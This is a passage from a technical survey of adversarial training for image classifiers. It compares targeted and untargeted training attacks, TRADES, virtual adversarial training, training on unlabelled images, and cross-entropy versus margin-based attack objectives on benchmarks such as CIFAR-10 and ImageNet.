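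Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the training objective, because an attack that lowers the loss for some wrong class no longer solves the inner maximization of the min-max problem. They added that the advice to use targets doesn't carry over to defences. Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than forcing any wrong answer, so an attack is more impressive if it succeeds with targets, but a defence is weaker if it resists only targeted attacks. This argument about what to train for is sound, but it can't explain why the released model collapsed, since that model failed against targeted attacks too.

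Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared least-likely and untargeted training directly on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset. The test was a random-target PGD attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts, at a budget of 16/255:

| Training batches | Training attack | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half attacked | Least likely | 46.3% | 9.4% |
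| Half attacked | Untargeted | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| All attacked | Least likely | 41.2% | 16.3% |
| All attacked | Untargeted | 19.6% | 12.5% |

With half-clean batches, untargeted training was better on both measures, even though the test attack had a target. With only attacked images in the batches, untargeted training lost most of its clean accuracy. This suggests a practical reason to use targets with a large budget, since the strongest attack can leave the model too little to learn from. Mosbach and colleagues also found that logit pairing helped, but much less than originally claimed. Adding it to half-clean, least-likely training raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5%.

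### Feature denoising and the untargeted tests

The ImageNet models in Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, withstood targeted attacks much better. These networks contain extra blocks that smooth the internal feature maps, where small perturbations of the image cause a lot of noise. Xie and colleagues trained them against attacks that took 30 PGD steps towards a random class, with a budget of 16/255. Training a 152-layer network took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

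Under random-target PGD, the network with denoising blocks had 55.7% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 42.6% after 2,000. The same network without the blocks had 52.5% and 39.2%, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training. Accuracy barely changed between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so the attack had enough steps, unlike in the evaluation of logit pairing. A related model won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers, who did not have access to the model.

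Untargeted attacks gave a very different result. Wang and Zhang tested the 152-layer network without denoising blocks alongside their own, which they had trained with two steps towards the most confusing class on 8 GPUs. Both attacks had 100 steps and a budget of 16/255:

| Training | Clean | Random target | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, random target | 62.3% | 41.7% | 7.3% |
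| Wang and Zhang, most confusing | 63.9% | 26.6% | 7.4% |

The denoising model of Xie and colleagues was 15 points better against the kind of attack it had trained on, but no better against untargeted attacks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, confirmed the weakness with a margin-type attack on 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks left the model with 7.5% accuracy and the version without denoising blocks with 6.3%.

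The random targets are probably not the only cause. Qin and colleagues' method, which penalizes curvature in the loss and uses no target class, scored only 6.1% at 16/255. They suspected that this budget is too large, because the attacked images seemed to contain visible parts of objects from other classes. At 4/255, the same method reached 47.0% under untargeted attack, and their retrained versions of standard adversarial training and feature denoising reached 39.7% and 38.9%.

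The results at 4/255 also show that a random-target test can miss much of a model's vulnerability. Against the standard adversarially trained model, the random-target attack produced its chosen class on 0.5% of images, while the untargeted attack lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 39.7%.

By then, adversarial training on ImageNet no longer required targeted attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on untargeted attacks in about two days, using one workstation with four GPUs. They saved time by using each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. The model kept 40% accuracy under untargeted PGD, and to their knowledge it was the first robust ImageNet model trained on untargeted attacks.

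### When does the robustness carry over?

A model resists every untargeted attack on an image exactly when no wrong class can overtake the true one:

$$\max_{t\neq y}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\big(z_t(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big)<0$$

The outer maximum runs over all wrong classes, and one weak point is enough for the model to fail. Random-target training instead reduces an average over classes. If only one of 999 wrong classes is within reach, the attack aims at it about once in a thousand draws, and the other draws may even move the image away from it. (For testing, one can simply attack the wrong classes in turn, but this is expensive to repeat at every training step.)

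Random targets should reduce robustness less when there are only ten classes. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, measured the reduction on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Switching standard adversarial training from untargeted to random-target PGD lowered robust accuracy by 5.58 points, to 45.94%, and raised clean accuracy by almost 3 points. The same switch lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES by only 0.76 points, to 52.32%. So when there are few classes, training on random targets can give substantial robustness to untargeted attacks, though usually less than untargeted training does.

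Levi and Kontorovich's own method treats the attacked images of each class as a separate class, which doubles the number of classes. They preferred random targets for it, partly because untargeted examples might cover only small regions of the possible inputs. Even so, robustness followed the strength of the attack:

| Training attack | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |
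| Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| Least likely target | 95.67% | 34.42% |

Greater variety did not make up for weaker attacks here, although it may have helped clean accuracy.

One recent result favours targeted attacks. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied attacks that add one fixed perturbation to many images to make a model answer with a chosen class. As baselines, they fine-tuned existing models on ordinary PGD examples, either untargeted or aimed at the attacker's class. Averaged over six models, accuracy under attack was 46.4% after targeted fine-tuning and 29.5% after untargeted fine-tuning, while the attacker succeeded 16.7% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. Untargeted fine-tuning also reduced clean accuracy more.

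However, Sun and colleagues told the defender which class the attacker would choose, an advantage they call unrealistic, and they tested only targeted attacks. Their result shows that aiming the training attack at a chosen class helps when the defender knows the attacker's target. Even then, TRADES did better in the same comparison without being told the class, with 81.6% accuracy and a 2.2% attack success rate.

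If a defender doesn't know the attacker's aim, targeted training has the best chance of resisting untargeted attacks when it targets the class that the current model most easily confuses with the true one. The training attack is then about as strong as an untargeted attack, so the main remaining reason to prefer it is that it makes one-step training more stable. A random start also provides much of that stability.

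## Can a training attack compare predictions instead of using the label?

An attack can look for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction, instead of pushing the image away from its true class or towards a wrong one. It tries to maximise the difference between the model's class probabilities for the clean image and those for the altered image. This comparison needs no label, so it also allows training on unlabelled images.

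### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They wanted better accuracy on ordinary images when only a few training images have labels. The attack is "virtual" because the model's current prediction stands in for the true label:

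$$r_{\text{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and the KL divergence weights each class by its probability on the clean image. The budget limits the total length of r, whereas the attacks described so far limit the change to each pixel separately. Training minimizes the usual loss on the labelled images plus the average of this divergence over all images, labelled or not.

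An ordinary gradient attack cannot get started on this objective. The gradient at an altered image x′ is

$$\nabla_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=\sum_k\big(p_k(x')-p_k(x)\big)\nabla z_k(x')$$

where z_k is the logit of class k. At the clean image the two predictions are equal, so every term is zero. The divergence has its minimum there, and the gradient gives no direction in which to leave it.

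Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. For a small r, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives at the clean image. The worst r of a given length points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most sharply. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has over nine million entries, so they avoid computing it and use power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. If H is diagonal with eigenvalues 10 and 1, one round turns the vector (0.6, 0.8) into (6, 0.8), or (0.99, 0.13) after rescaling, which is already close to the eigenvector with eigenvalue 10.

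The product of H and a vector d is approximately the gradient a tiny distance along d, divided by that distance. With one round, the attack therefore moves the image by a millionth in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and then moves the original image by the full budget along that gradient. Further rounds brought no substantial improvement.

With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, a small network trained this way had a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% when random perturbations replaced the virtual adversarial ones. This shows that the attack finds useful directions for smoothing the model, but errors on clean images don't measure robustness.

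An attack that maximizes divergence can also make the model more confident in its answer instead of less. The quadratic approximation does not distinguish these cases, because it gives r and −r the same value. Suppose a two-class model's "cat" logit exceeds its "dog" logit by 1, so the probability of "cat" is 0.73, and the budget lets an attack change this gap by up to 3 in either direction. Lowering the gap to −2 changes the answer to "dog" and gives a divergence of 1.01. Raising it to 4 makes the model 98% sure of "cat" and gives a divergence of 0.51. If the random start raises the gap slightly, the gradient keeps raising it, and the attack ends at the local maximum of 4, where the answer is still "cat".

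Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, suspected this problem in their own experiments. They got better results by attacking the model's most likely class for the clean image as if it were the true label. This gives the attack a definite direction without using the label, and in the example it always lowers the gap. Kurakin and colleagues had made the same substitution in a one-step attack to prevent label leaking.

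### From robust error to TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a similar attack by a different route. They started from the robust error, the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer, and split it into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$$

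The natural error counts images that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error counts images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

The two parts can conflict. In an example from the paper, the data are points on a line and the true class alternates every ε units. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%. A training loss therefore needs a setting for the weight of each part.

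Neither part can be minimized directly, because both count errors and so have no useful gradient. For two classes, let y be +1 or −1 and let the sign of the score f(x) be the model's answer. The boundary error is the probability that the answer is right, f(x)y > 0, and that some x′ within the budget gets a different answer, f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Zhang and colleagues bound it from above:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}\;\le\;\Pr\big[\exists x':\,f(x)f(x')\le 0\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

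The first inequality drops the condition that the clean answer is right. This can only increase the probability, and it removes the label. The second replaces the count with a smooth function φ that is at least 1 whenever the two answers differ, such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)). A similar function of f(x)y bounds the natural error. For several classes, cross-entropy and KL divergence take the place of φ, which gives the TRADES loss: cross-entropy on the clean image plus β = 1/λ times the largest KL divergence the attack can find. (The two predictions can trade places in the KL term. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the released TRADES code puts the clean prediction first, as virtual adversarial training does.)

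The attack increases the KL divergence without using the label, and the weight update then reduces it at the image the attack found. The gradient is zero at the original image, so the attack first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest difference between pixel values in an 8-bit image. It then takes ten PGD steps of 0.007, with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

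Splitting the errors of published CIFAR-10 models shows what β does. These figures come from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report under 20-step PGD:

| Model | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 increased natural error by about 4 points and reduced boundary error by 11. The comparison with Mądry and colleagues is harder to interpret because the training schedules also differed. When Uesato and colleagues retrained the Mądry method, mainly changing to a shorter schedule, its robust accuracy rose from 47.0% to 52.9%. They also tested the β = 6 TRADES model with a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, and its robust accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.6%. In 2025, TRADES outperformed both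 targeted and untargeted PGD training in tests by Sun and colleagues.

### Training on unlabelled images

Robustness seems to need much more training data than ordinary accuracy does. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry et al. was almost perfectly robust on its training images but only about 46% robust on test images. Most of the test failures were boundary errors, and the KL term that controls those errors doesn't use labels, so extra images might help even without labels. Uesato et al. and Carmon et al. independently tested this idea in 2019.

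Both teams also used pseudo-labels, which are the answers of an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images. A method can use pseudo-labels in its outer loss and still have a label-free attack, so the table separates the two. It covers only what happens to the unlabelled images:

| Method | What the attack works against | What the weights learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Online targets (Uesato) | The model's current most likely class | KL to the current prediction |
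| Fixed targets (Uesato) | The pseudo-label | Cross-entropy with the pseudo-label |
| UAT++ (Uesato) | The pseudo-label | Both of these losses |
| Robust self-training (Carmon) | The whole current prediction, through KL | Clean cross-entropy with the pseudo-label, plus KL |
| Consistency only (Carmon) | The whole current prediction, through KL | KL alone |

Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed those of 32,000 others. Training on only the labelled images gave a robust accuracy of 32.5% under a 20-step attack. Adding the unlabelled images and training with online targets, their only method whose attack uses no labels, raised this by 12.9 points. A version of virtual adversarial training with a single full-size step scored 6.4 points lower than online targets, so the strength of the attack mattered here too. Their UAT++ method reached 54.1%, close to the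 55.5% of a model trained with the true labels of all 36,000 images.

The pseudo-labels didn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced half of them with random wrong classes, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points. They think this is because even a wrongly labelled image trains the model to make the same prediction for nearby images.

Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the large web collection from which CIFAR-10 originally came. The classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels had a test accuracy of 96.0%. All the models below use the KL attack and β = 6, and the test is a PGD attack that the team tuned against its own best model:

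| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Extra images, KL only | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Extra images, KL and pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The label-free loss alone gained only about 1 point from half a million images, while adding pseudo-labels to the outer loss gained another 6. Carmon and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-labels were accurate enough for the model to learn from directly, whereas a robust model's own predictions are too inaccurate to help much. The attack itself worked well without labels, so this result supports putting label information in the outer loss. Self-training without an attack brought clean accuracy to 96.4% but left robust accuracy at 0%.

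The team could compare pseudo-labels with real ones on the house-number dataset SVHN. Training on the 73,000 core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

Both papers also prove, in a simple model, that the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabelled. The two classes are clouds of points around a vector μ and its negative, and the classifier estimates μ by averaging the points after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. A point with the wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ on average instead of μ. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the average still points in the direction of μ but is a third as long, and adding points reduces the noise. Robustness requires a precise estimate because an attack can exploit small errors in every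 coordinate at once.

On unlabelled data, a model can make its clean and attacked predictions agree by giving every class the same probability on every image. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen unless they fixed the targets or stopped the weight update from changing the clean prediction. In Carmon and colleagues' setting, stopping the update from changing the clean prediction made no difference.

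The extra images must also be relevant. When Uesato and colleagues kept the TRADES architecture, adding 200,000 Tiny Images raised accuracy under their strongest attack by less than 1 point. Adding 500,000 made the model worse, which they attribute to images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Their best result, 56.3%, required a network about three times as deep. The two teams' best models scored within about 1 point of each other under the TRADES test attack, but the models differed in too many other ways to show which training attack was better.

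### Contrastive attacks

An attack can also do without class probabilities. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of an image, called views, belong together. For a view a, its partner b and a set of candidates that includes b and views of other images, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\,s(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\,s(a,k)/\tau}}$$

where s measures the similarity of two feature vectors and τ is a constant. Two methods from 2020, RoCL by Kim, Tack and Hwang and ACL by Jiang and colleagues, use an attack that increases this loss, so it pushes a view's features away from its partner's and towards those of other images. Training then reduces the loss on the perturbed views. Labels come in only afterwards, for example to fit a simple classifier on top of the features.

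The contrastive loss is less closely tied to classification errors than KL divergence is. If the other images include a second cat, moving a cat's features towards it raises the loss without bringing the image closer to a wrong class. Early methods of this kind reached a robust accuracy of about 38% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Luo, Wang and Wang raised this to about 46% in 2023 with DynACL, which trains the features without human labels. Standard supervised adversarial training reaches roughly the same accuracy on a network of the same size. DynACL weakens the random changes to the images as training goes on, and its strongest version adds a final stage with pseudo-labels from clustering.

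### When the clean prediction is wrong

The main objection to comparing predictions is that the attack can correct the prediction on an image that the model misclassifies. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.3 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". An attack that changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 achieves a KL divergence of 0.40, but the model now classifies the image correctly. The KL term then penalizes the model for the difference, which pulls the correct prediction on the altered image back towards "dog".

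The problem arises because the TRADES derivation drops the condition f(x)y > 0. The bound is still valid, but it also covers images that have no boundary error to reduce. TRADES limits this problem in two ways. The cross-entropy term pushes the clean prediction towards the true class, and the weight update for the KL term changes both predictions, so it also moves the wrong prediction towards the right one.

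*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats the objection and describes MART, a 2020 method that treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently, as a response to it. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, instead replace the clean image as the point of comparison. They perturb each image to make its true class more likely, and call the result an inverse adversarial example. Their outer loss is

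$$-\ln p_y(\hat x)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar p\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big)$$

where x̂ is the attacked image and p̄ is the prediction for the inverse example, averaged over earlier epochs once training has settled. If the inverse perturbation corrects a misclassified image, the model learns to match a correct prediction. To save time, all images of a class share one inverse perturbation, which gets a single gradient step per batch.

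Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.5% / 48.9% | 54.4% / 23.1% | 90.6% / 52.6% |
| MART | 82.2% / 48.0% | 54.8% / 24.6% | 89.9% / 48.4% |
| Inverse adversaries | 85.0% / 49.1% | 59.6% / 25.7% | 93.3% / 52.5% |

Inverse adversaries improved clean accuracy on all three datasets but clearly improved robustness over TRADES only on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset on which the models misclassify over 40% of clean images. This fits the objection, since wrong comparison points should matter most where they are most common.

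The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10 that wrong comparison points reduce robustness. With a separate inverse perturbation for each image and no averaging or other additions, the method scored 48.3% under AutoAttack, slightly below TRADES, so the full method's small lead comes from the additions. Both the attack and the inverse perturbation also use the true label, so unlabelled images would again need pseudo-labels, which comparing predictions had avoided.

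## Why can maximizing cross-entropy miss an adversarial example?

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but an answer is wrong when any wrong class has a higher probability than the true one. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore pick a perturbation that leaves the answer right, even when another would make it wrong. This can happen even if the attack finds the exact maximum. Robey and colleagues base their case for a different inner objective mainly on this failure.

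### The non-zero-sum argument

The ideal min-max problem is a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to raise the classification error and the defender tries to lower it. Replacing the error with cross-entropy keeps the game zero-sum, but Robey and colleagues argue that this replacement works only for the defender.

Cross-entropy (in base-2 logarithms) is an upper bound on the error, so minimizing it helps the defender limit errors. If training brings its average on attacked images down to 0.2, at most 20% of the answers on those images can be wrong. Maximizing it doesn't guarantee the attacker an error, because an image can have a cross-entropy of 3 and still be classified correctly. To force an error, the attacker needs a quantity that is high only when the answer is wrong. The attacker and defender then have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

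Their example compares two perturbations of the same image. With ten classes, and natural logarithms from here on, it looks like this:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Highest probability of a wrong class | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Margin loss | −0.10 | 0.04 |

Perturbation A spreads the probability almost evenly over all ten classes, so the true class has a low probability but still ranks first. Perturbation B leaves the true class with a much higher probability but gives one wrong class an even higher one. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects A, so the model appears to withstand the attack even though B would cause a misclassification. The gap in cross-entropy grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, A's cross-entropy is close to 6.9, while B's is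 still 0.71.

This also makes training less effective, because the model trains on A instead of B. Robey and colleagues blame the same weakness for robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images peaks and then declines as training continues.

### A separate attack for each wrong class

The proposed replacement is the margin loss, maximized over both the perturbation and the wrong class. Proposition 1 in the paper says that this settles the question for any model. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that reaches it makes the model answer wrongly. If it is not, no perturbation within the budget does. This follows because the margin loss is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. (Croce and Hein had already noted in 2020 that the margin loss has a positive maximum whenever an adversarial example exists.)

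Robey and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called BETA, for "best targeted attack":

1. Start a separate perturbation for every wrong class.
2. For each wrong class, take a gradient step that increases its logit minus the true class's logit, then project the result back into the budget and the valid range of pixel values.
3. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
4. Compare the final margins and keep the perturbation with the largest one.

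Training then updates the model's weights to reduce cross-entropy on the perturbation that BETA kept. A smoothed variant uses all the perturbations in the update and emphasizes those with larger margins.

With K classes, BETA runs K − 1 attacks on each example, which is nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. A ten-step attack on a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes 90 gradient computations instead of 10, which makes training much slower.

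The extra computation is less of a problem in testing. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, a 30-step BETA attack gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster on average. However, AutoAttack's own targeted margin attack, also run for 30 steps, did at least as well as BETA on all nine.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed attacking each wrong class in turn, in a test called MultiTargeted. Ordinary PGD often restarts from several random points with the same loss, whereas MultiTargeted aims each restart at a different wrong class and maximizes that class's logit minus the true class's logit. To save time, it can target only the few wrong classes with the highest logits. With the same amount of computation, targeting just the top two beat ordinary PGD on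 three of four CIFAR-10 models.

Gowal and colleagues separated the classes for a different reason. They were worried that gradient ascent would get stuck, which can happen even with the margin loss. Suppose the attack can change one number up or down. Increasing it raises the logit of class 1, but never enough to overtake the true class, while decreasing it lets class 2 overtake. The margin loss uses the highest wrong logit, so its graph is a V. An attack that starts on the right side of the V increases the number to its limit and fails. If half of the possible starting points lie on each side, at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted targets each wrong class once, so it always succeeds in this example.

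Gowal and colleagues repeated this with a million random three-class linear classifiers. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes could be reached, the rate fell to 92.39%. They prove that on a linear model with K classes, MultiTargeted finds the worst perturbation within K − 1 runs, so in this setting it always finds an adversarial example if one exists.

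Robey and colleagues point out that this theorem covers only linear models, whereas their proposition holds for any model. But the proposition only describes what the exact maximum would mean. The theorem's guarantee that gradient ascent will reach the maximum doesn't extend to deep networks, so BETA can also miss adversarial examples. On an MNIST model that is far from linear around its training images, Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD was slightly better than MultiTargeted for the same computation, reducing accuracy to 88.21% rather than 88.43%.

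### How much can cross-entropy miss?

The ten-class example is valid, but cross-entropy and the margin are much more closely related than it suggests. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define a soft margin, which replaces the highest wrong-class logit with a smooth combination of all of them:

$$s=\ln\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}-z_y$$

A little algebra turns cross-entropy into a function of s alone:

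$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}}=\ln\big(1+e^{s}\big)$$

This function always increases with s, so whatever maximizes cross-entropy also maximizes the soft margin. And the soft margin is never far from the ordinary margin m:

$$m\;\le\;s\;\le\;m+\ln(K-1)$$

The margin and the soft margin are nearly equal when one wrong class has almost all of the wrong-class probability. They differ most, by ln(K − 1), when all the wrong classes are tied. For the altered cat photograph with logits 1, 1.5 and 0, the margin is 0.5 and the soft margin is 0.70.

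These inequalities limit what an exact cross-entropy attack can miss. Suppose some perturbation within the budget reaches a margin of m*. Its soft margin is at least m*, so the soft margin at the cross-entropy maximum is also at least m*, and the ordinary margin there is at least m* − ln(K − 1). The attack therefore always succeeds if some perturbation within the budget has a margin above ln(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000. With such a perturbation, the model gives a wrong class more than K − 1 times the probability of the true one.

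A classifier must be right if it gives the true class a probability above one half, and wrong if it gives it less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, an exact maximum of the cross-entropy below 0.69 therefore proves that the image has no adversarial example, and one above 2.30 proves that the attack has found one. The attack can miss an adversarial example only when the maximum is between these values. Perturbation A, at 2.21, is near the top of this range.

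Robey and colleagues give a second example in which the attack really does fail at the exact maximum. A linear classifier with three classes computes the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ from two inputs. The first class is the true one, the starting point is (0, −1), and the attack can move this point a distance of up to 0.8:

| | Start | Cross-entropy maximum | Margin maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | (0, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (0.57, −0.43) |
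| Logits | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Margin loss | −1 | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong |

The cross-entropy attack uses its whole budget to lower the true logit, which helps both wrong classes equally but not enough for either to overtake it. The margin attack uses part of the budget to raise the logit of one wrong class. The best attainable margin, 0.13, is well below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

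This failure depends on how unsure the model is. Multiplying all three logits by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the cross-entropy maximum to about (0.54, −0.41), where the model's prediction is wrong. Larger logits concentrate the wrong-class probability on the most likely wrong class, so the soft margin behaves much like the ordinary margin.

It is hard to say how often the problem occurs on real images, because nobody can compute the exact maxima for a deep network. Comparisons of attacks give a rough idea. Robey and colleagues tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, using the best checkpoint of each:

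| Training method | Accuracy under 40-step PGD | Accuracy under 10-step BETA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.9% | 43.6% |
| TRADES | 47.8% | 44.3% |
| MART | 48.4% | 44.8% |

BETA found adversarial examples for another 2 to 4% of the images. But it also used more than twice as many gradient computations and searched in nine directions, so the objective explains only part of the improvement.

Gowal and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with equal computation and a carefully tuned version of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the model of Mądry and colleagues had 44.51% accuracy under PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted, and the TRADES model had 53.70% and 53.07%. They also report that cross-entropy and the margin loss work equally well on most models. So on well-trained models, the choice between these two objectives probably changes the measured robustness by a few percentage points at most.

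### When the search is at fault

An attack can also fail because gradient ascent never gets near the maximum, even when the objective is a good one. With cross-entropy, the usual cause is the vanishing gradient of a very confident model, described earlier as an example of gradient masking. Ding and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient equals the gradient of the soft margin multiplied by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is smaller. If there are two classes and the true logit leads by 10, it is about 22,000 times smaller.

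The size of the gradient matters to PGD only when it is small enough to round to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. After the division, the same attack found many more adversarial examples.

Maximizing the soft margin instead of cross-entropy fixes this flaw by removing the factor that shrinks the gradient. It doesn't help in the three-class example above, because it leaves the exact maximum where it was, and in that example the maximum itself is in the wrong place.

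The maximum of cross-entropy is misleading when the model spreads its probability over several wrong classes, while the gradient vanishes when the model assigns almost all its probability to one class. Larger logits reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

Tests that compare only final accuracies cannot separate the two problems. Across 43 models, Croce and Hein found an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with their best standard PGD attack on cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Better step sizes lowered the cross-entropy figure only to 54.00%. The loss mattered more than the step size here, but the models included defences that mask their gradients, so the gap of over 4 points is probably larger than it would be for ordinary adversarially trained models.

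The margin loss also has search problems. Its gradient jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes, and Ding and colleagues switched to a smoother loss partly because of this instability. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but that cross-entropy beat it on some models. Exactly maximizing the margin loss would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, so the search must have failed on those models. Switching between the two losses within a run always gave a stronger attack than using either alone.

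### What changes with only two classes?

With two classes there is only one wrong class, ln(K − 1) is zero, and the soft margin equals the ordinary margin. Cross-entropy and the margin then have exactly the same maximum. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, use a more general form of this fact. As before, the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the score f(x) is the model's answer. For any loss φ that never increases with its argument,

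$$\sup_{x'}\phi\big(y f(x')\big)=\phi\Big(\inf_{x'} y f(x')\Big)$$

where x′ ranges over the inputs within the budget. The worst input is the one that pushes the score furthest towards the wrong label, whichever such loss the attack uses.

Mianjy and Arora propose a related method, which Robey and colleagues describe as equivalent to an attack on a "reflected" cross-entropy loss. For two classes, cross-entropy is φ(a) = ln(1 + e^(−a)) with a = yf(x), and reflecting it gives −φ(−a) = −ln(1 + e^a). The reflected loss is never above zero, so it is a lower bound on the error, as the non-zero-sum argument requires. But like cross-entropy, it decreases with a, so both losses have their maximum in the same place. Only their gradients differ. The slope of cross-entropy has size 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true class, while the slope of the reflected loss has size p_y.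 If p_y is 0.9999, the first is 0.0001 and the second is 0.9999. Mianjy and Arora prove that their method converges, and Robey and colleagues credit it with better robustness, but with two classes any benefit must come from making the maximum easier to find.

Theorists have also studied whether the defender's half of the game is sound. A loss is consistent if every sequence of classifiers that brings the average loss down to its minimum also brings the error down to its minimum. Calibration is the same requirement at one input at a time. In ordinary classification the two are equivalent, and common convex losses such as two-class cross-entropy satisfy both. (A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards.)

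With an attacker, this breaks down. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, extended this to classifiers of any form. The trouble comes from inputs for which both labels are equally likely. There, the average loss of a score a is

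$$\tfrac12\phi(a)+\tfrac12\phi(-a)$$

When both labels are equally likely, the average cross-entropy is 0.69 at a score of 0 and 1.13 at a score of 2 or −2, so training pulls the score towards 0. This is harmless without an attacker, since any answer is wrong half the time, but an attacker can flip the sign of a score near 0 with a tiny change to the input.

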